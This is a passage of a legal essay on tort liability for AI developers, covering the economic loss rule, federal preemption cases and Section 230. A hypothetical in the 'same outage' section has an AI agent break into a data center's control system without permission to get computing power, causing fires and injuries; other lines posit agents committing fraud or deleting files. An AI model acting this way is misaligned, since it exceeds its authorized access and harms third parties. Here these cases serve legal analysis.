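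Cardozo also worried in that case that a broad negligence duty would make it pointless to prove fraud, and this worry is harder to answer. Ramakrishnan's duty would have a similar effect for AI, because a developer that never meant to deceive anyone would be as liable to its model's victims as if it had defrauded them.

A second proposal in the same article would further expose developers to liability. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness from a clear malfunction, without expert testimony, and one of his definitions of a malfunction is behavior that would be seriously unlawful if a human did it. A customer who proved that the model committed fraud would establish the duty and also have enough evidence of carelessness to reach a jury. The developer could still win by convincing the jury that it had tested the model properly. His justification is that developers have nearly all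 of the technical evidence, and many of the experts who could explain it used to work for them.

Hacking fits the proposal less well than fraud does. Only people who relied on a lie can sue for deceit, but any number of people may depend on a hacked computer. An agent that shut down a payment network could cost thousands of shops their sales and their suppliers money. A court would need another way to limit who can sue, and New Jersey's identifiable-class test is the most obvious candidate.

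The boundary of the duty is also uncertain. Ramakrishnan sees a plausible case for covering a customer-service model that makes an unauthorized offer on which a customer relies, even though a human employee who did the same would commit neither a crime nor a tort. He finds a compelling case for covering a model that publishes someone's secrets, although the existing privacy tort requires recklessness and the duty could impose a significant cost on developers. He reasonably says that each extension needs its own justification, but a developer could not tell in advance which extensions courts would accept.

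### Vicarious, product and strict liability

Under vicarious liability, a company is liable for a tort committed by someone acting on its behalf, even if the company was careful. Employers are already liable for some frauds their employees commit. If courts treated a model like an employee, its developer or user could be liable for the victim's financial loss, and the economic loss rule would not bar the claim. This would help fraud victims more than the other main alternatives to Ramakrishnan's duty.

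He acknowledges this advantage but thinks the analogy fails in practice. An employer is liable only for what an employee does within the job. If a user asks an agent to buy party supplies, and the agent gets into an unrelated conversation and defrauds someone, it would be a stretch to call the fraud part of the agent's task. Once anyone can download a model and run it, the model no longer acts for its developer in any ordinary sense. Vicarious liability would also not cover a testing firm that overlooked a model's obvious tendency to commit fraud, because the model does not act for the testing firm.

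Ramakrishnan finds product liability more promising, arguing that a fraudulent sales agent fails to meet consumers' legitimate expectations of safety. But most states, following cases like *Seely* and *East River*, keep the economic loss rule in product liability, so a consumer who lost only money would face the same bar. Product liability would mainly help people with physical injuries, who would not have to prove carelessness. According to Ramakrishnan, it would also do little about harm a model causes before its developer sells or distributes it, or after someone steals it.

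Gabriel Weil, another law professor, proposes strict liability and punitive damages for advanced AI in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (forthcoming 2027). Scholars who favor strict liability usually start from the law on abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, which makes a company pay for the damage it causes even if it was careful. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue proposes that manufacturers and deployers pay for all physical injuries from AI use, regardless of fault, partly because they can prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

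Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that developers don't capture all the benefits their models bring to others. If they had to pay for all the harm, they might withhold useful capabilities. A more basic problem is that the traditional strict liability rule for abnormally dangerous activities covers physical harm, so it would leave out people with purely financial losses, as the economic loss rule does, unless a court or legislature extended it. If the harm were large enough to bankrupt the developer, victims wouldn't be fully compensated under either strict liability or negligence.

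### The same outage under different rules

In a hypothetical case, a software firm tells an AI agent to finish a project quickly. To get more computing power, the agent breaks into the control system of a data center that the firm has no permission to use, and overrides the cooling. Servers overheat and catch fire, three technicians suffer burns, and 400 businesses that rent server space are offline for a week. The agent's developer had carelessly skipped tests that would have revealed the danger. Only the software firm has a contract with the developer.

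| Loss | Amount | Majority rule | Ramakrishnan's duty, read broadly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technicians' injuries and lost wages | $2 million | Recoverable | Recoverable |
| Data center's destroyed servers | $8 million | Recoverable | Recoverable |
| Data center's lost profit | $10 million | Recoverable | Recoverable |
| Lost profit of the 400 businesses | $150 million | Barred | Recoverable |
| Losses of those businesses' own customers and suppliers | $30 million | Barred | Barred |
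| **Total recoverable** | **of $200 million** | **$20 million (10%)** | **$170 million (85%)** |

Under the majority rule, the developer pays a tenth of the loss it caused. Product liability or strict liability would not raise that share, although the technicians and the data center would no longer have to prove that the developer was careless.

The 85% figure depends on which law a court uses as a model for the duty. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets anyone who suffers loss from a violation sue, and its definition of loss includes revenue lost when service is interrupted, so a duty modeled on it could protect the 400 businesses. If the court used trespass to property instead, the duty would protect only whoever possesses the computers, and the share would fall back to 10%. Ramakrishnan does not say how a court should choose.

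The duty would add nothing if the agent had made an honest mistake. Suppose the data center had used the agent to manage its cooling, and the agent misread a sensor. A human technician who did that would be careless but would not have committed a crime or an intentional tort. The 400 businesses would recover nothing from the developer under either rule, and the data center's contract with the developer might limit what it could recover on its own $18 million claim.

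## How federal law displaces state tort claims

The technicians burned in the data-center fire could sue under any version of the economic loss rule, but preemption could still defeat their claims because it can apply to any kind of loss. The outcome would depend mostly on the wording Congress chose and on what a federal agency had already decided about the product.

Courts usually look first for express preemption, a clause in which Congress states what state law it displaces. If there is no such clause, or the claim falls outside it, they ask whether federal regulation occupies a whole field, leaving no room for state law (field preemption), and then whether the claim conflicts with federal law. A conflict exists if the defendant cannot obey both laws (impossibility preemption), or if it can but the state law would frustrate a federal purpose (obstacle preemption). A claim that falls outside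 an express clause can therefore still be preempted, as in *Geier*, the airbag case, where the driver's claim failed because of an implied conflict.

### The presumption against preemption

In *Rice v. Santa Fe Elevator* (1947), the Supreme Court presumed that federal law does not displace the states' traditional powers unless that was "the clear and manifest purpose of Congress." Those powers include protecting health and safety, which states do partly through tort law. In 2005 the Court wrote that under this presumption, if two readings of a statute were equally plausible, it would have a duty to choose the one that disfavors preemption.

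But the Court applies the presumption inconsistently, so a plaintiff can cite it but would be unwise to depend on it. Adkins and colleagues list seven decisions between 2000 and 2013 that found preemption without relying on the presumption. In a 2016 case about Puerto Rico's debts, the Court suggested that the presumption does not apply when a statute has an express preemption clause. Four federal appeals courts have adopted that view, while the Third Circuit still uses the presumption in areas that states have historically regulated. *The Pre-emption Presumption* (1998) had already argued that courts displace common-law claims by finding that they obstruct some vague congressional purpose, regardless of what Congress wrote about preemption.

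### When a jury verdict is a "requirement"

Many federal statutes forbid states to impose "requirements" that differ from the federal ones. The Supreme Court usually reads that word to cover common-law duties as well as state statutes and regulations. A company that loses a suit over a missing warning must add the warning or expect to keep paying damages, which is why the Court has called tort liability "a potent method of governing conduct."

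*Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992) shows how much a federal statute's wording matters. After Rose Cipollone died of lung cancer, her family continued her suit against three cigarette makers. The 1965 federal labeling law had barred states from requiring any "statement" about smoking and health in cigarette advertising, and the Court held that this did not block tort suits. In 1969 Congress replaced that provision with a ban on any state "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" in cigarette advertising. The new wording blocked the family's claims that advertising after that change should have carried stronger warnings.

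The family could still sue over express promises, because a company imposes those obligations on itself, and over false statements of fact, because the duty not to deceive is not based on smoking and health. Suits over broken promises and fraud can also avoid the economic loss rule, so a plaintiff who can prove either has a better chance of overcoming both preemption and that rule.

### Approved and cleared devices

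In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a 1976 federal statute barred a patient's state tort claims against a medical device manufacturer. The statute forbids states from imposing safety requirements on a device "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. Charles Riegel and his wife had sued Medtronic for negligence and strict liability after one of its balloon catheters burst in his diseased artery in 1996 and he needed emergency bypass surgery. His doctor had inflated the catheter to ten atmospheres, although its label set a limit of eight and warned against using it in arteries like his.

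The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had granted the catheter premarket approval, a process in which the agency spends an average of 1,200 hours on each application and weighs the device's benefits against its risks. After approval, the manufacturer needs the FDA's permission to change the design or label in a way that affects safety. Scalia treated the approved specifications as federal requirements, so a jury that found the design negligent would require a device different from the one the FDA approved. He added that a jury sees the patient a design injured, but not the patients it helped.

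Lora Lohr's pacemaker also failed, and she too needed emergency surgery, but the Court let her sue the same company in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996). The FDA had only cleared her pacemaker as "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale before 1976, a review that took about 20 hours on average. The agency had never formally decided that the pacemaker was safe, so her claim did not contradict any specific federal requirement.

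The FDA clears far more devices than it approves. In 2005 it cleared 3,148 and approved 32. It has also cleared, rather than approved, most AI-enabled medical devices on the market, so a patient injured by one is usually in Lohr's position, not Riegel's. Members of Congress introduced bills in response to *Riegel* in 2009 and 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*, but none became law.

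### From *Bates* to *Durnell*

A ban on "different" requirements leaves room for a state duty that matches a federal one, and a suit based on such a duty is called a parallel claim. In *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), 29 Texas peanut farmers alleged that Dow's weedkiller Strongarm had stunted their crops in alkaline soil, although its label recommended it wherever peanuts grow. The federal pesticide statute bars states from imposing labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" its own. The Supreme Court held that this provision does not bar claims about a pesticide's design or testing, which are not about labels. Claims about the label could also survive if the state duty was equivalent to the federal ban on "misbranded" pesticides, which covers false statements and missing warnings. The Court sent the case back for lower courts to compare the two duties.

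John Durnell relied on the same reasoning. He had used Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label carried no cancer warning. He argued that Missouri law and the federal statute impose the same duty because both require adequate warnings. Most courts had accepted this argument in Roundup cases, but on June 25, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected it by seven votes to two in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026) and reversed the judgment.

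Justice Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, thought Durnell had compared the two laws at "far too high a level of generality." The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had repeatedly concluded that glyphosate, Roundup's active ingredient, was unlikely to cause cancer. It had approved the label without a cancer warning, and its regulations required Monsanto to use that label. Following *Riegel*, Kavanaugh treated the approval as the federal requirement, so a verdict demanding a cancer warning imposed an additional requirement. He distinguished *Bates* because the EPA had not reviewed whether Dow's product worked, whereas it does review safety.

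Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Gorsuch, answered that, under the statute, registration is only preliminary evidence that a label is lawful. She pointed out that the EPA approved a Roundup label in 1999 but penalized Monsanto in 2000 for selling a misbranded product, because it could leak or spray onto someone who followed the label's directions. If Monsanto could break federal law by using an approved label, it is hard to see how the approval settled what federal law required. Kavanaugh relied on the government's assurance that the EPA does not bring such cases, but that assurance is hard to reconcile with the 2000 penalty.

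The ruling immediately affects other Roundup plaintiffs. WPLN's *U.S. Supreme Court backs Monsanto in its fight against liability* reported experts' view that a win for Monsanto could sharply limit what it owes in the tens of thousands of suits still pending. The law firm Dechert expects the reasoning to reach over-the-counter drugs, cosmetics and certain foods, which are governed by statutes with similar clauses. Parallel claims are also harder to plead now, because once an agency has reached a specific conclusion about a product's warnings, a plaintiff can no longer rely on a general federal duty to warn. The pesticide clause still covers only labeling and packaging, and Kavanaugh noted that a state could ban a pesticide outright.

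Justice Thomas joined the majority but questioned whether an agency's decisions, which are not laws passed by Congress, can preempt state law. If the Court came to share that doubt, it could weaken the preemption defense wherever that defense rests on an agency's approval. No federal statute currently requires an agency to approve general-purpose AI models before release, so their developers have nothing like the Roundup label to rely on.

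### Occupied fields

Field preemption displaces even state law that agrees with federal law, and it has defeated some tort suits. In *Kurns v. Railroad Friction Products* (2012), the Supreme Court barred claims over a railroad worker's exposure to asbestos in locomotive parts because federal law occupies the field of locomotive equipment.

But courts hesitate to infer that Congress meant to leave injured people without a remedy. Federal law also occupies the field of nuclear safety, yet in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984) the Court allowed punitive damages for an employee's plutonium contamination. Congress had provided no federal remedy for such injuries, and the Court found it "difficult to believe" that Congress would have removed all recourse without saying so. Congress has passed no comprehensive regulatory statute for AI, so a developer would have little basis for arguing that federal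 law occupies the field.

### Could the defendant have acted alone?

In the Supreme Court's standard example of impossibility, federal law bans avocados with more than 7% oil and a state bans those with less than 8%, so no one can legally sell an avocado in that state. Real cases are rarely this clear, and two drug cases had opposite outcomes because of who controlled the label.

Diana Levine developed gangrene after an injection of the anti-nausea drug Phenergan, and doctors amputated her forearm. A Vermont jury found the drug's label inadequate. The manufacturer, Wyeth, argued that the FDA's approval of the label preempted her claim, but in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) the Supreme Court let the verdict stand. FDA rules allow the manufacturer of a brand-name drug to strengthen a warning without waiting for approval, so Wyeth could have complied with both federal and state law. Unlike the device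 statute, the drug statute had no clause expressly preempting her claim.

Gladys Mensing and Julie Demahy developed a severe movement disorder after taking a generic drug for years. Federal law requires a generic drug's label to match the brand-name label, so the manufacturers could only ask the FDA for help in changing both. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Court held that state law could not require a company to do something it could do only with the federal government's "special permission and assistance." The majority admitted that the result "makes little sense" from the women's point of view, because they could have sued if their pharmacists had given them the brand-name version.

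Two years later, in *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett*, the Court rejected the argument that a generic manufacturer could obey both laws by not selling the drug, because that option would exist in nearly every case and make the defense meaningless. Manufacturers of brand-name drugs can still use the defense, but under a 2019 decision they must show that they fully informed the FDA about the need for the warning and that the agency rejected the change.

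An AI developer that can retrain a model or add a warning without federal approval is in Wyeth's position. That freedom would not help a plaintiff if federal law expressly barred states from adding requirements. In *Durnell*, Jackson cited at least six occasions on which the EPA had let companies add cancer warnings to pesticide labels without prior approval. Kavanaugh answered that even if Monsanto could have added a warning freely, a state rule requiring one would still add to federal law.

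### Did the regulator want to preserve a choice?

Obstacle preemption depends on why a regulator left a company free to choose. Alexis Geier's 1987 Honda had seatbelts but no airbag. The Department of Transportation (DOT) was then phasing in "passive restraints," such as airbags and automatic seatbelts, which protect people who take no action. It deliberately let manufacturers use a mix of them to keep costs down, encourage better designs and give the public time to accept airbags. The Court reasoned that a state duty to install airbags in all similar cars would have defeated that plan, and ruled against Geier five to four.

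*Williamson v. Mazda* (2011) concerned a passenger who died in a minivan seat that had only a lap belt. Federal rules let manufacturers install either a lap belt or a lap-and-shoulder belt there. Mazda argued that *Geier* protected its choice, but the Court disagreed. The DOT had allowed lap-only belts mainly because it thought lap-and-shoulder belts would cost too much for the benefit in those seats. Justice Breyer, who also wrote *Geier*, reasoned that if such a cost judgment were enough to preempt state tort suits, almost every federal minimum standard would become a maximum.

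The distinction is sensible, but it makes a victim's claim depend on how a judge reads an agency's old explanations. Thomas has rejected obstacle preemption since *Wyeth* because it lets judges strike down state law for conflicting with purposes that Congress never enacted. Gorsuch has joined him, but in 2023 Adkins and colleagues described their position as a minority view.

### What a savings clause protects

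The car-safety statute provides that meeting a federal standard does not "exempt any person from any liability under common law." In *Geier*, this savings clause helped persuade the Court that the statute's ban on differing state "standards" did not expressly cover tort suits. But the Court held that the clause did not prevent conflict preemption, or even make it harder for Honda to prove a conflict. It ruled that Geier's claim was preempted because it conflicted with a federal safety standard.

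A clause preserving existing common-law remedies has a similar weakness. In 1998 the Court held that such a clause in the federal communications statute did not save claims inconsistent with federal law. Some statutes give stronger protection by providing that nothing in them preempts a given kind of state law, and courts have generally applied that wording as written. After the Court struck down a Massachusetts law penalizing companies that did business with Burma, Congress responded in some later statutes by expressly allowing states to adopt their own sanctions.

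A broad federal ban on state laws can also have an exception for one subject. Shawn Montgomery lost a leg when a truck veered off course and hit his stopped tractor-trailer in Illinois. He sued C.H. Robinson, the broker that arranged the shipment, for negligently hiring a trucking company with a poor federal safety rating. Federal law bars state laws "related to a price, route, or service" of trucking companies and brokers, wording modeled on the Airline Deregulation Act. But it preserves states' "safety regulatory authority" with respect to motor vehicles.

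Federal appeals courts had split over such claims until May 14, 2026, when the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously allowed them in *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC* (2026). Everyone agreed that a state's authority over safety includes common-law duties, so the dispute was whether a broker's choice of trucking company concerns motor vehicles. Justice Barrett held that it does, because the company's trucks will carry the goods.

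Kavanaugh agreed but thought the case was close. Congress had required trucking companies, but not brokers, to carry insurance, which suggested that it did not expect suits against brokers. He was persuaded mainly because Congress had deregulated the industry's economics but not its safety. Federal law also sets almost no safety standards for how brokers choose trucking companies, and he doubted that Congress meant to let brokers operate in a "black hole."

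The safety exception does not help a shipper that loses only money through a broker's carelessness. Barrett noted that state laws on trucking prices, routes and services remain preempted if they have no relationship to safety. A federal AI statute with a similar exception would probably preserve claims for bodily injury, but could bar claims for purely financial loss, which the economic loss rule already restricts.

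### When a regulator declines to act

In 1990 the Coast Guard studied propeller guards for motorboats and decided not to require them. Five years later Jeanne Sprietsma fell from a boat, and its propeller killed her. Her husband sued the engine's manufacturer, arguing that the engine should have had a guard. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court unanimously let the suit proceed.

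The boat-safety statute forbids states to enforce "a law or regulation" that differs from federal boat standards. The Court read those words to mean only statutes and regulations. It reasoned that the article "a" suggested a discrete enactment, that "regulation" would be redundant if "law" included everything, and that a savings clause preserved common-law liability. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) quotes a close variant, "any law or regulation," from the AI moratorium that the Senate struck from a 2025 budget bill.

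The manufacturer also argued that the Coast Guard's decision displaced state law. But the Coast Guard had explained only that the accident data did not justify a national rule, and the Court found that explanation consistent with state tort suits. A particular engine could still be unreasonably dangerous even if the evidence did not support a rule covering every boat.

In *Durnell*, the EPA also declined to require a warning, but it approved a specific label that Monsanto then had to use, and Congress had barred states from adding to federal labeling requirements. The Coast Guard had approved nothing and had left manufacturers free to install guards.

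An agency's decision not to regulate can occasionally preempt state law on its own. The Court recognized in *Ray v. Atlantic Richfield* (1978) that this happens when the decision amounts to a ruling that no such regulation is appropriate. If a federal agency studied chatbots and merely decided against new rules, its decision would probably not block a suit, just as the Coast Guard's did not.

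## Federal statutes that already block software suits

A federal statute can block a software suit even if Congress did not write it with software in mind. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 let airlines set their own fares and routes, and Congress included a preemption clause so that states could not bring the old regulation back. In 2025 a court relied on that clause to dismiss the passengers' suit against CrowdStrike over its faulty update of July 19, 2024.

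### Stranded passengers and the Airline Deregulation Act

The complaint alleged that the outage led to up to 46,000 delayed flights and more than 5,100 cancellations on the first day, according to Bloomberg Tax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage*. Eight passengers sued for negligence and public nuisance on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. Julio del Rio paid for new flights and Uber rides and used a day of paid leave. Alicia and Philip Kirby bought hotel rooms, clothes, toiletries and medication, and Christopher and Sara Harlan paid a house-sitter. Jennie Aguayo lost wages and also had anxiety, chest pains and headaches.

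Most of these losses are purely financial, so the economic loss rule would have threatened the negligence claims in many states. Judge Robert Pitman of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas did not need to consider the rule in *Del Rio v. CrowdStrike* (2025), because he dismissed the whole suit as preempted on June 18. The dismissal included Aguayo's claim for her physical symptoms.

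The Airline Deregulation Act bars states from enforcing any law "related to a price, route, or service of an air carrier". In 1992 the US Supreme Court read "related to" to cover any state action with a connection to those subjects, unless the link is "too tenuous, remote, or peripheral". Federal courts in Texas apply this reading to common-law claims and count ticketing, boarding, food and baggage handling as airline services, along with the flight itself.

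Pitman thought the passengers could not have sued the airlines, because their complaints about delays, rebooking, hotels and meals all concerned airline services. Six weeks earlier, a federal judge in Georgia had rejected similar claims against Delta over the same outage. Pitman thought suing a vendor instead made no difference, because the claims still concerned airline services.

He relied on two earlier cases about airline vendors and personal data. In *In re American Airlines Privacy Litigation* (2005), passengers alleged that a vendor that helped maintain the airline's website had disclosed their information to research firms. A Texas federal judge dismissed their state tort claims against both the vendor and the research firms, because the vendor's conduct related to the reservation part of ticketing. In *Pica v. Delta* (2019), customers sued Delta and the vendor that provided its voice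 and chat support, alleging that negligence had led to a data breach. A California federal judge held that the claims against the vendor were preempted. Victims of such a breach are therefore worse off than the UPMC employees in Pennsylvania, because a state court can relax its own economic loss rule but cannot override the federal statute.

Pitman's second ground was that liability would significantly affect airline services. If CrowdStrike had to compensate stranded passengers across the country, cybersecurity vendors would have a reason to change how they served airlines and to charge them more. The passengers had also argued that the suit would help prevent future mass shutdowns, and Pitman took this to mean that the suit was supposed to change how airlines' computer systems worked.

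The Fifth Circuit affirmed on May 20, 2026, in an unpublished decision that contains only the word "affirmed" and a reference to a court rule, so it is unclear which of Pitman's two grounds the judges accepted. By early June, the passengers had asked the full court to rehear the case, emphasizing the stress and physical injuries they had suffered while stranded (Chiem, 2026, *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit*).

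### Injuries from operating an aircraft

The physical injuries matter because courts do not apply the Act to every claim against an airline. The Fifth Circuit allows state claims for personal injuries caused by operating or maintaining an aircraft, partly because federal law requires airlines to carry insurance for such injuries. That requirement would make little sense if nobody could sue over them.

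Federal law does not block every suit over an injury on a plane. In *Day v. SkyWest* (2022), a federal appeals court let a passenger sue after an employee carelessly pushed a beverage cart down the aisle. But the Fifth Circuit rejected a passenger's claim that cramped seating caused a blood clot, because a duty to provide more legroom would affect fares. Another appeals court rejected a woman's claim for emotional distress after FedEx mistakenly delivered a package of marijuana to her, because a ruling for her could have changed how the company checked addresses.

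Pitman treated the CrowdStrike passengers like the FedEx customer because they did not allege that anyone had flown or maintained a plane badly. The complaint did mention that the outage had affected systems for calculating aircraft weight. If an AI system miscalculated the weight and the plane crashed, injured passengers would have a strong argument that the exception covered them. But if the system only failed to clear the plane for takeoff, passengers' claims for a missed day's work would look like del Rio's.

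### Should the Act protect a vendor to every industry?

The passengers argued that CrowdStrike sells the same security software to many industries, so its duty to test an update has no particular connection to airlines. Pitman, following *Pica*, answered that the Act covers a vendor to the extent that the services at issue relate to the airline's services. That approach makes sense for a company that runs booking pages for both an airline and a hotel, because its work for the airline is part of selling tickets.

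It is a less natural fit for CrowdStrike, whose software protected the computers that airlines used to provide their services. But the passengers made the connection themselves by alleging that they relied on CrowdStrike to keep planes flying on schedule. A negligence plaintiff usually has to plead something like this to show that the defendant could foresee the harm. The more strongly the passengers showed foreseeability, the more closely their claims related to airline services.

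The second ground is weaker because it has no obvious limit. Any supplier that faces more liability may raise its prices, whether it sells airlines fuel, electricity or food. In View from the Wing's *CrowdStrike Stranded Passengers*, the travel writer Gary Leff thinks CrowdStrike has the better argument under existing law, but he criticizes the ruling for extending a shield that already protects airlines too well. He points out that Delta can sue while its passengers cannot. Delta's suit could also lead vendors to charge airlines more, yet its tort claims are proceeding in Georgia.

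Pitman's reasoning has some force here. If a vendor had to pay every stranded traveler, an airline would be much more expensive to serve than an office with the same number of computers, so the cost would fall on airlines in particular. CrowdStrike also had other reasons to be careful. *Commitments and Contingencies*, a disclosure in its 2026 annual report, lists about $178 million in expenses from the incident over two fiscal years, after insurance.

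An AI company that supplies an airline's customer-service agent would be in much the same position as the vendor in *Pica*. If the agent carelessly canceled a family's tickets, the Act would probably defeat a negligence claim against the developer. A 1995 Supreme Court decision lets passengers enforce an airline's own promises, but passengers usually have no contract with the airline's software supplier.

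### Section 230 and other people's words

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from liability for what other people post on them. Its main provision bars treating the provider of an "interactive computer service" as the publisher or speaker of information that came from "another information content provider". Section 230(e)(3) expressly preempts any claim or liability under state or local law that is "inconsistent with this section", but lets states enforce consistent laws.

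Section 230 immunity applies to severe physical harm as well as financial loss. In *Doe v. Snap* (2025), the Delaware Superior Court dismissed a suit on behalf of a girl whom a man had befriended on Snapchat and later sexually assaulted. The defendants were Snap; Apple, which offered the app in its store; and Verizon, which supplied allegedly inadequate filtering software. According to *Section 230 Preempts Predator Access Claims Against Apple, Snap, and Verizon* on Eric Goldman's blog, all three used Section 230 to defeat claims of negligence, product liability and false advertising.

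Those messages plainly came from another person, but the developer's own model composes a chatbot's answer. The statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information. A developer would therefore lose the immunity even if it shared responsibility for an answer with the user who wrote the prompt. Former Representative Chris Cox, who co-wrote the statute, took this view in 2023, as Reason's *Does Section 230 Protect AI* recounts. During a Supreme Court argument that year, Justice Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated poetry and polemics go "beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content", in remarks quoted by GZERO Media.

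The developer's best reply is that a model only rearranges what other people wrote in its training data. An article in the Daily Journal by a lawyer for Robby Starbuck, an activist who is suing Google over its chatbots' statements about him, disputes this. It cites the legal scholar Eugene Volokh's observation that people also build sentences from words and patterns they have seen before, which does not excuse them from libel. It also argues that some falsehoods have no earlier author. The company Wolf River, for example, alleges in its suit that Google's AI Overview made claims that appeared nowhere on the internet and cited sources that did not contain them.

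Starbuck's lawyer has an obvious interest in this argument, but it is persuasive when a model invents facts. It is less persuasive when a model accurately repeats a newspaper's false report or condenses a user's post, because someone else supplied the information. A summary can add a meaning that the original lacked, so a court would have to decide whether the false part came from the source or the model.

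Rulings about older kinds of platforms only partly settle the matter. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) contrasts a 2024 California federal decision, which held that X kept its immunity when it used generative AI to moderate posts, with two decisions about Meta's advertising tools. In the Meta cases, judges thought that helping to write or improve an advertisement might make Meta partly responsible for its content, and treated this as a question of fact. Appeals courts also disagree about whether immunity covers recommendation algorithms. The Second Circuit held in 2019 that it covered Facebook's, but in 2024 the Third Circuit refused to extend it to TikTok's, which had shown a child a video of a dangerous "Blackout Challenge".

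### What AI companies have argued so far

No court had explicitly extended Section 230 to a generative model's output by February 2026, according to the Daily Journal article, and Crowell & Moring still called the issue one of first impression in August. Courts have not settled it largely because AI companies have not asked for a ruling in the leading cases.

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued after ChatGPT falsely connected him with embezzlement. OpenAI won in 2025 under ordinary defamation law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* suggests that OpenAI did not invoke Section 230 because it could win without risking a bad precedent. Character.AI had not raised the defense in Megan Garcia's suit either, and one interviewee told Fortune (2025) this was a sign that companies doubt it would work.

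Starbuck's case followed the same pattern. He alleges that Google's chatbots generated false sexual assault accusations and a false criminal record for him, and that one of them produced a response acknowledging that it had given false statements about him to more than 2.8 million users. Google moved to dismiss on three grounds, disputing damages, whether anyone else had received the statements, and whether Google had acted with the degree of fault that a public figure must prove. In *Starbuck v. Google*, Adams (2026) denied the motion on July 24 under Delaware's lenient pleading standard. She did not have to decide whether Google or someone else was the source of the statements, and took no position on whether such claims are viable in principle.

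These cases are weak evidence of how a court would rule if a developer did invoke Section 230, but together with the statute's definition of a content provider, they suggest the developer would usually lose. Section 230 also has little bearing on claims that an AI agent deleted a customer's files or broke into a server, because those claims do not treat the developer as a publisher.

The statute could still leave some victims of AI output without a defendant who can pay. If a scammer uses a model to write a fake investment pitch and posts it on a social network, the network can argue that the pitch came from another content provider. The victim could sue the model's developer, but the economic loss rule would be the main obstacle.

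Plaintiffs increasingly avoid Section 230 by suing over a product's design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let parents sue after a fatal high-speed crash over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. The court allowed the claim because it concerned Snap's own feature, not anyone's message. Claims Journal (2026) reported that juries in California and New Mexico awarded more than $381 million that year in suits based on similar theories against large social media companies, though appeals were pending. An AI developer makes more of the design choices than a social network does, so people harmed by a chatbot should be at least as able to sue on this basis.

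### Medical devices, cars and health plans

Some industries that use AI have preemption clauses of their own.

| Use of AI | What the federal clause blocks | Likely result for a negligence claim |
|---|---|---|
| Medical device with FDA premarket approval | State safety requirements that differ from or add to federal ones | Preempted, unless the manufacturer broke a federal requirement |
| Car | State safety standards that are not identical to a federal standard on the same aspect of performance | Usually allowed |
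| Employee health plan | State laws that "relate to" the plan | Preempted if it concerns denied coverage, usually allowed if it concerns treatment |

Under *Riegel*, the device clause still blocks most claims over the few AI-enabled devices with premarket approval, but applying it is harder because manufacturers keep changing their software. Since 2022, federal law has let the FDA approve a plan for future changes, which the manufacturer can then make without a new application. If an update followed an approved plan, a claim that the manufacturer should have trained the model differently would probably fail. If the manufacturer skipped a test that the plan required, an injured patient could bring a parallel claim.

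Much medical AI falls outside the device clause. Under a 2016 law, some software that advises doctors does not count as a device if the doctor can independently review the basis for its advice. A general-purpose chatbot that has never gone through FDA review also has no approved design for a jury to contradict. The clause would therefore give OpenAI little defense against the parents who blame ChatGPT's medication schedule for their daughter's death.

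Under *Geier*, a car manufacturer must show that a claim conflicts with federal regulation to block it. Federal standards cover equipment much more than how well software drives. Under *Williamson*, a minimum standard for a feature such as automatic braking usually leaves room for a stricter state duty.

In *Varela v. FCA US* (2022), the Arizona Supreme Court let a family sue the maker of a Jeep that lacked automatic emergency braking and had hit their car. Federal regulators had chosen to encourage the technology without yet requiring it, and the manufacturer argued that this choice displaced state law. The court disagreed, much as the US Supreme Court had in the boat propeller case. Claims about driving software can also succeed at trial. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash involving its Autopilot system and ordered it to pay about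 $243 million.

Health plans are the hardest of these areas for plaintiffs. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) governs most health coverage that private employers provide, and its preemption clause, like the airline statute's, broadly covers state laws that "relate to" its subject. In *Aetna Health v. Davila* (2004), the Supreme Court held that patients could not use Texas law to sue their plans' administrators for carelessly refusing to cover treatment. They could sue under ERISA, but it generally lets patients recover only the denied benefit, not damages for the resulting injury. If an AI tool wrongly rejects a $5,000 hospital stay and the patient suffers $500,000 in harm, the patient may recover only $5,000.

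This can also protect an outside company that helps decide on coverage. In *Corcoran v. United HealthCare* (1992), an employer's plan hired United to review whether hospital stays were necessary. A doctor wanted a woman with a high-risk pregnancy hospitalized, but United approved only part-time home nursing, and the fetus died while no nurse was on duty. The Fifth Circuit held the parents' state claim preempted and acknowledged that this left them without a remedy. The developer of an AI system that made the same recommendation would cite *Corcoran*. The case would be much less useful to a doctor who relied on a faulty AI diagnosis while treating a patient, because courts generally leave ordinary malpractice claims to state law.

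Patients have begun to sue over insurers' algorithms, with mixed results. Legis1's summary of a Congressional Research Service report describes a district court ruling that ERISA did not preempt state consumer-protection claims against private insurers. ERISA's savings clause exempts state laws that regulate insurance from preemption, but ordinary negligence law does not fit that category well. Courts have held that the Medicare statute's own preemption clause bars similar claims against Medicare Advantage plans, the private version of Medicare.

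In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* (2025), families alleged that the company had used an algorithm to cut off Medicare Advantage patients' coverage for care after they left the hospital. A federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of their state-law claims as preempted but let the claims based on the insurance contract continue. Patients normally have no such contract with an independent developer that supplies an insurer's algorithm.

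## Proposed federal AI laws and the fate of state tort claims

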